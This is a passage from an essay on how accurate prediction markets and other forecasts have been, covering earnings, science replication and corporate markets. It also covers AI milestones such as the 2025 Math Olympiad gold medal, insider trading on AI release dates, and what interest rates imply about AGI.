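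Price changes on Polymarket tended to come before analysts' revisions in the same direction, which is better evidence that prices contained something new. In October 2025, after Tesla reported strong vehicle deliveries, the price of its earnings contract rose from 44 to 80 cents in under an hour, and analysts raised their forecasts later. Tesla then missed the forecast, so in this case the market reacted faster than analysts but in the wrong direction.

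Gómez-Cram and colleagues also tested what explains share price moves on the day of an earnings announcement. The gap between actual earnings and the analysts' forecast explained 3.6% of the variation. Adding the gap between the contract's outcome and its price raised this to 5.8%. Some of that increase may come from investors caring whether a company beat the forecast at all, regardless of how accurate the contract's price was.

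### What financial economists think

In 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of finance professors whether prediction markets give "substantially more accurate" forecasts of major economic variables than traditional sources such as surveys of professional forecasters. Several objected to the word "substantially". Stefan Nagel of Chicago thought markets were probably a little better and clearly more timely. Campbell Harvey of Duke said they might be slightly more accurate, but that there was too little data for a good test.

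Five of the 14 professors who commented stressed that prices update continuously or that surveys go stale. David Thesmar of MIT compared a market to extra forecasters who have an incentive to be right but aren't necessarily as well informed. That seems a fair reading of the Kalshi results, where the case for better timing is much stronger than for smaller errors.

### Scientists and employees as traders

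Some markets restrict trading to people who know the subject. Researchers planning to repeat published experiments, for example, have asked other scientists to bet on which results will hold up. The organizers sponsor these markets by supplying the money to trade with, and they usually survey the same scientists before trading starts.

Gordon and colleagues pooled four of these projects, which covered 103 published findings, in *Predicting replicability* (2021). Prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings. That is more impressive than a similar percentage on company earnings, because only about half of the findings held up. But the average answer to a survey taken before trading correlated with the outcomes almost as well as the final price did (0.56 compared with 0.58).

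Scientists did much worse at predicting new experiments. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) set up markets on 22 hypotheses in a social science program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Only 39 people traded, and neither the markets nor a survey predicted the results well, perhaps because nobody could yet know the answers.

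Anyone can bet on scientific questions on public exchanges. In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared some prices with specialists' views. The chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record was 34% on Polymarket, 32% on Kalshi and 28% in the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's model. Such close agreement isn't surprising, because temperature data are public and traders can copy models like his.

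Markets and experts agreed less about disease. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year reached 19%, then later fell to 5%, with $14 million traded. An infectious disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". At a 4% interest rate, the seven-month wait for settlement could explain about 2 cents of that 5-cent price. The rest looks more like the usual overpricing of long shots, which heavy trading doesn't always remove.

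In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and a third firm ran among their own employees. Ford's employees, for example, forecast vehicle sales. The markets' average squared error was as much as 25% lower than that of the firms' own expert forecasts. Prices in Google's market were too optimistic about the company, but as the marginal-trader hypothesis describes, experienced and successful traders bet against that optimism, and the bias shrank over time.

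Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) says that internal markets at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and other institutions had mixed success and were all small. A poll may do better with so few traders. In laboratory experiments, Healy and colleagues found in 2010 that small groups made more accurate forecasts on a complicated problem by giving estimates in several rounds than by trading.

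### AI forecasters

Forecasting programs built on large language models now answer many of the same questions as traders and superforecasters. In early 2026, Brown wrote that AI forecasters had not yet matched superforecasters but were catching up fast. A team of elite human forecasters at Metaculus gave AI a 95% chance of beating every human by 2030. AI models have improved a lot since Brown wrote, so his comparison is better evidence of the trend than of how well AI forecasters perform now.

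Prediction markets are harder to match on some subjects than on others. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares good forecasters with a baseline of answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. In an analysis of sports questions, prediction markets improved on that baseline by only 0.04, scoring about 0.21. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13, scoring about 0.12. An AI system could therefore come close to market prices on sport without knowing much, but coming equally close to the professionals on geopolitics would be a real achievement.

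A fair test also has to stop the AI from copying the market price, because a program that repeats the price will tie with the market without adding anything. A more useful test is whether combining the AI's forecast with the price beats the price alone, as Brown did with the superforecasters. The test must also use questions whose answers the model couldn't have seen in training. Even then, published results may leave out the best systems, because anyone whose program reliably beats the price can earn more by trading on its forecasts than by publishing them.

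Cheap AI research could greatly reduce the money that somebody has to lose. In the earlier LMSR example, a sponsor who wanted to cover $250 of research into a 10-point correction needed a *b* of about $12,400 and could lose up to $8,600. If an AI system can do the same research for $1, a *b* of about $50 is enough, and the sponsor can lose at most $34. A few small bets by noise traders could also pay for the research. But a sponsor with access to the same system could pay the dollar directly, without a market. A market would then be worth running only if its traders had better systems or information that the sponsor's system couldn't find.

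## How market forecasts have done on questions about AI

People also bet on AI itself, for instance on when a company will release a model or whether an AI will pass some test. Nobody seems to have published scores for the settled AI contracts as a group, as Crane and Strumpf did for elections, which leaves only individual contracts to examine. Picking the ones with surprising results would be misleading, so it is safer to choose an event first and then look at the contracts on it, whatever their prices were.

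The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good test of forecasts about AI. Manifold and Polymarket both had contracts on whether an AI would win gold, Metaculus had forecasts on closely related questions, and forecasters knew roughly when the results would be announced.

### Gold at the Math Olympiad

The IMO is a yearly contest for high school students, with six problems that each require a written proof. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score, and Google announced the same result for its own model two days later. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the two models solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold.

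Manifold's main contract on the question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, came out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. By early 2022, Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. On July 12, 2025, a week before OpenAI's announcement, the contract's price was 45%, and about 2,900 people had traded it.

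A second contract, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had different rules and far fewer traders. Its price fell from 51% on May 24 to 44% on July 1, and to 38% by July 9, the day before the event began.

| What had to happen | Platform | Money | Price of "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | Manifold | Play | 45% a week before the announcement | Happened |
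| An AI wins gold within the contest's time limits, reported within a month | Manifold | Play | 51% eight weeks before, 44% at 18 days, 38% at 10 days | Happened |
| Either of two outside competitions shows that an AI has won | Polymarket | Real | 0.1% in the last trades | Apparently settled as "no" |
| An AI that the public could already use wins gold | Manifold | Play | n/a | Settled as "no" |

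These prices got less accurate as the answer approached, although prices usually get more accurate. On the second contract, the squared error rose from 0.24 in May to 0.38 in July. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Manifold prices then fell further, to about 26%. By then the problems were public, and the best model that anyone outside the companies could test had scored only about 31% of the points.

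Traders also seem to have read too much into the companies' silence. Suppose they start at 60% and think there is a 50% chance that a hint will be public by July if a company is on course for gold. Out of 100 such cases, 60 would end in gold, and 30 of those would produce a hint. If no hint appears, that leaves 30 successes and 40 failures, so the price should fall to 43%. If companies are so secretive that only one success in ten produces a hint, the price should fall only to 57%.

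The 45% forecast may still have been reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the result depended heavily on which problems came up. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, neither company would have won gold. The outcome is also weak evidence against the traders, because even a forecast of 90% would have given it only twice the probability that they did.

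Still, staff at OpenAI and Google who had seen what their unreleased models could do knew much more than the price reflected. They had little reason to trade on Manifold, where they could win only play money.

A researcher outside the companies wouldn't have earned much even on Polymarket. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists 7,740 transactions on Polymarket's 2025 IMO contract, with a total volume of about $1 million. If we treat all of them as noise and use the same rough method as for Kalshi's COVID-19 contracts, a lone researcher who could typically move the estimate by 20 cents would have expected to earn about $1,100. That might pay for testing a few public models, but it wouldn't be enough to learn about the unreleased ones.

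### What counts as a gold medal

A contract's price can be far from the probability of the event people think it covers. Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would get a gold medal at the IMO by the end of 2025. Two companies' models had reached the gold-medal score by July, yet "yes" last traded at a tenth of a cent.

The reason is the settlement rule, which required one of two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge called for the AI's code to be public before the first day of the IMO, and OpenAI and Google had both used unreleased models. The traders who paid 99.9 cents for "no" were right about the contract, but the price badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what AI could do.

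Polymarket then used the same wording for 2026. Struct shows trades at 82 cents on that contract, with only $6,000 in volume from 99 traders. By the same rough method, a researcher could expect to earn about $30 on it. The 82-cent price probably reflects both the chance that an openly released model wins one of the prizes and the chance that Polymarket's voters will interpret the rule more loosely this time.

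Manifold users wrote contracts for several narrower versions of the question. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as "no" on July 29. Traders on *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* argued over a paper in which researchers had added scaffolding, meaning software that guides the model through a problem, to an existing model and given it small hints on two problems. One trader who wanted to disqualify the paper admitted having a stake in the decision.

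Christiano tried to prevent such arguments by writing detailed rules for the original bet. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit. A company couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. But he and Yudkowsky had never agreed on whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. Christiano said he would have given the looser, end-of-year version about 10%, a quarter more than his original estimate of 8%.

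The same problem affects benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI. In July 2025, one Manifold trader bet that scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 would rise quickly. Scores did rise when xAI's Grok 4 did well on the test, but the price didn't move. The trader had misunderstood the contract, which counted only entries to a prize competition that limited each entry to about $50 of computing and banned calls to outside models.

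### Release dates and monthly rankings

Contracts on which AI model will top a ranking at the end of the month, or on when a company will release its next model, avoid some of these difficulties. They settle within weeks, so traders don't tie up their money for long, and they appeal to people who want a quick result.

A good score on the monthly rankings would not mean much, though, because anyone can look up the current leader. If the leader keeps first place in nine months out of ten, a trader who gives it 90% every month will have an average Brier score of 0.09, far better than any market's score on the 2024 presidential race. A better test is whether prices anticipate the month when the lead changes, which usually depends on an unannounced release.

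The rules for markets on AI can also be vague. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a paper on betting with language models, examined a Kalshi event called "What will be the top AI model this month?" One contract paid if a particular version of Anthropic's Claude was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't specify which of several well-known rankings to use.

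Suppose a model has a 90% chance of leading one ranking and a 20% chance of leading another, and traders think there is a 70% chance that Kalshi will use the first. The right price is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 cents, which differs from the model's chance of leading either ranking. According to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member decides such cases on Kalshi. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners. UMA voters therefore have a reason to guess how others will vote, which works well when the true answer is obvious and less well when the wording is unclear.

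### Traders who already know

Release dates are well suited to insider trading, because a company chooses the date and many of its employees know it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on sites including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

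The data company Unusual Whales looked for similar cases in Polymarket's public records, checking each account's age, trading history and the amount staked. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the company flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all on events involving OpenAI since March 2023. Some were on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486, an average of about $24,000 each.

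Some of these traders, like the suspicious accounts in military markets, may have been lucky or noticed a public clue, but the cluster of 13 is harder to explain that way.

The best-documented insider-trading case at an AI company involves a Google employee charged over bets on popular searches, not on AI. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, software engineer Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

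If all of these bets won, Spagnuolo paid an average of about 70 cents for contracts that paid a dollar. The people on the other side lost $1.2 million, and the public got early information about search rankings that Google was about to publish anyway. This one account staked more on these questions than all traders together traded on whether an AI would win gold at the IMO.

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information. On AI, the value of that information depends on the question. Forty hours' notice of a new browser is of little use to anyone outside the industry. Several months' notice of a model that could win IMO gold would have been useful to mathematicians and governments, but there is no sign that insiders supplied it. One commenter on Manifold's second IMO contract suspected another trader of having inside information, yet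 the price kept falling.

Insiders sometimes reveal information without being paid. On May 20, 2023, a Manifold user created three play-money markets on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The user apparently knew that one was coming, so creating the markets revealed information before anyone had traded. Ten days later, a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war came out, with hundreds of prominent signatories.

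### Forecasts made without a market

People who forecast AI without trading have mostly underestimated its progress, and some of their early errors were very large. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned contests on the forecasting site Hypermind, where people competed for prizes by predicting benchmark scores. Their central forecast was that the best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

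In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting both risks to humanity and progress in AI (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

Manifold's 45% looks far better than either figure, but its traders had seen three more years of progress. Metaculus is a fairer comparison. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. Those forecasters gave even odds to a publicly available model by December, so they should have given better than even odds to any AI, including unreleased ones. They therefore seem to have been more optimistic in March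 than Manifold's traders were in July. However, only 21 people had answered, and the question's terms differed from Manifold's. On Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which had 284 forecasters, the median was 2026.

Forecasts made in early 2025 for the rest of that year did reasonably well. Epoch AI compared the median answers in an online survey with the results and found the forecasts about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and much too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

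Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with some of Epoch AI's.

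| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
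| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in August 2025 as part of a panel, and was more optimistic than most of its members. In the FrontierMath rows, survey respondents who answered around the start of 2025 expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. They may have been quicker to accept the 24% score reported for OpenAI's o3 model, up from the previous 2%.

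These misses were all underestimates, but they aren't independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he and many others guessed something between the old trend and the new one. That single misjudgment would make nearly every benchmark forecast too low, just as one national polling error can affect every battleground state. Forecasters who underestimated AI in these years could overestimate it if progress slows.

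Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's own median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, looks too high. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions. Since it gives no probabilities, we can't tell how difficult the predictions were, and so whether this is a good record.

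Traders made the same mistake about the IMO, where prices were below 50% and falling when AI won the medal. I think their error was milder than those of the experts and superforecasters in 2022, but it was no smaller than that of the Metaculus forecasters that year. This is a single event, but there is no sign that trading protected people from a bias that nearly everyone shared.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. A trader who knew better could have corrected the price, but the people with the best information were at AI companies. In Todd's scoring, the leaders of those companies came closest to the truth. OpenAI forbids its employees to use confidential information in prediction markets, and other firms have good reason to do the same. Outsiders can listen to what the leaders say in public, but they have to allow for the leaders having products to sell.

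### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise came from famous mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median respondent didn't expect an AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that an AI would solve such a problem by December 2027.

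Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on September 8, 2026, that OpenAI's system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The system showed that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning a smooth flow can develop infinite values.

Outsiders could hardly have researched this in advance. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. The surest way to find out whether AI could solve the problem was to spend that money trying. If a market using the LMSR had opened at Todd's 7%, its *b* would have had to be nearly $3.8 million for even a perfectly informed trader to win $10 million.

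The wording of a contract matters here as much as it did at the IMO. OpenAI said it wouldn't seek the prize, and nobody has collected prize money for any problem that AI has helped to solve. A contract on whether an AI will solve a Millennium problem in 2026 should therefore resolve "yes", but one on whether the institute will award a prize for an AI's solution in 2026 will almost certainly resolve "no". Somebody writing rules might choose the second contract because it is easier to settle, but it is nearly useless as a forecast of what AI can do.

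### Questions that have not settled

The most debated questions, such as when AI will match humans at nearly everything, are largely unsettled, so they can't yet show how accurate forecasts are. Astral Codex Ten lists several that Polymarket and Kalshi don't really cover, including whether scaling up current methods will lead all the way to general AI, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

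Prices on long-term questions about AI are hard to interpret because traders' money is tied up until the contract settles. Suppose a contract on general AI by the end of 2035, nine years away, has a true chance of 50%. At 4% interest, a trader who plans to hold until settlement has no reason to correct a price between 35 and 65 cents.

Traders also have less reason to bet on "yes" than its probability suggests, because the payout could be worth less to them. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less to the winner, and if it kills everyone, no one will be alive to collect. The price would therefore tend to be too low even if traders had perfectly good judgment.

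Some of the questions are also conditional. One on Astral Codex Ten's list is whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. A sponsor could open one market on China's position if the sales go ahead and another on its position if they don't, and compare the prices. But the US government may be more willing to sell chips when America is far ahead. China would then tend to be further behind when sales happen, which would make selling look safer than it is. For elections, Astral Codex Ten suggests a partial remedy of having people bet on what the conditional prices will be just before the vote, when most of the background facts are known. The same idea could help with chip sales if the decision has a known date.

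Forecasts can reveal overconfidence even before the outcomes are known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in the next few years. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of the respondents could be right. Respondents could answer "between 0 and 100", so the question didn't force them to give narrow ranges.

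### Interest rates and stock prices

Financial markets might be a better source on the distant future, because they already hold trillions of dollars in savings. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, one of the authors of the Works in Progress essay, made this case in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

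*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when the essay appeared, so its authors concluded that investors weren't expecting either outcome within the next few decades.

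That is good evidence that investors weren't confident of such a change, but much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a modest chance. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there. In the same model, the 30-year real rate would be about 8.3% if investors were certain of the jump. If they gave it a 10% chance, the rate would be only about 3.3%, which is hard to distinguish from the 3% it would be with no chance of a jump. Even at 50% it would be 4.7%. The rate rises so little because a bond is worth most to its owner if growth doesn't jump and the owner is poorer, so investors keep paying for that protection.

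Other things move interest rates by as much, including government borrowing and central banks' decisions. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. An investor who thinks bond traders are ignoring AI has to bet against long-term bonds for years, and prices could move further against the bet in the meantime.

Stock prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also brings higher interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. If dividends grow at *g* forever, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With the values above and no risk of extinction, *r* − *g* is 1% whether the economy grows at 2% or 10%, so the two effects cancel. A rise in one AI company's share price may also mean only that investors expect the company to take business from its rivals.
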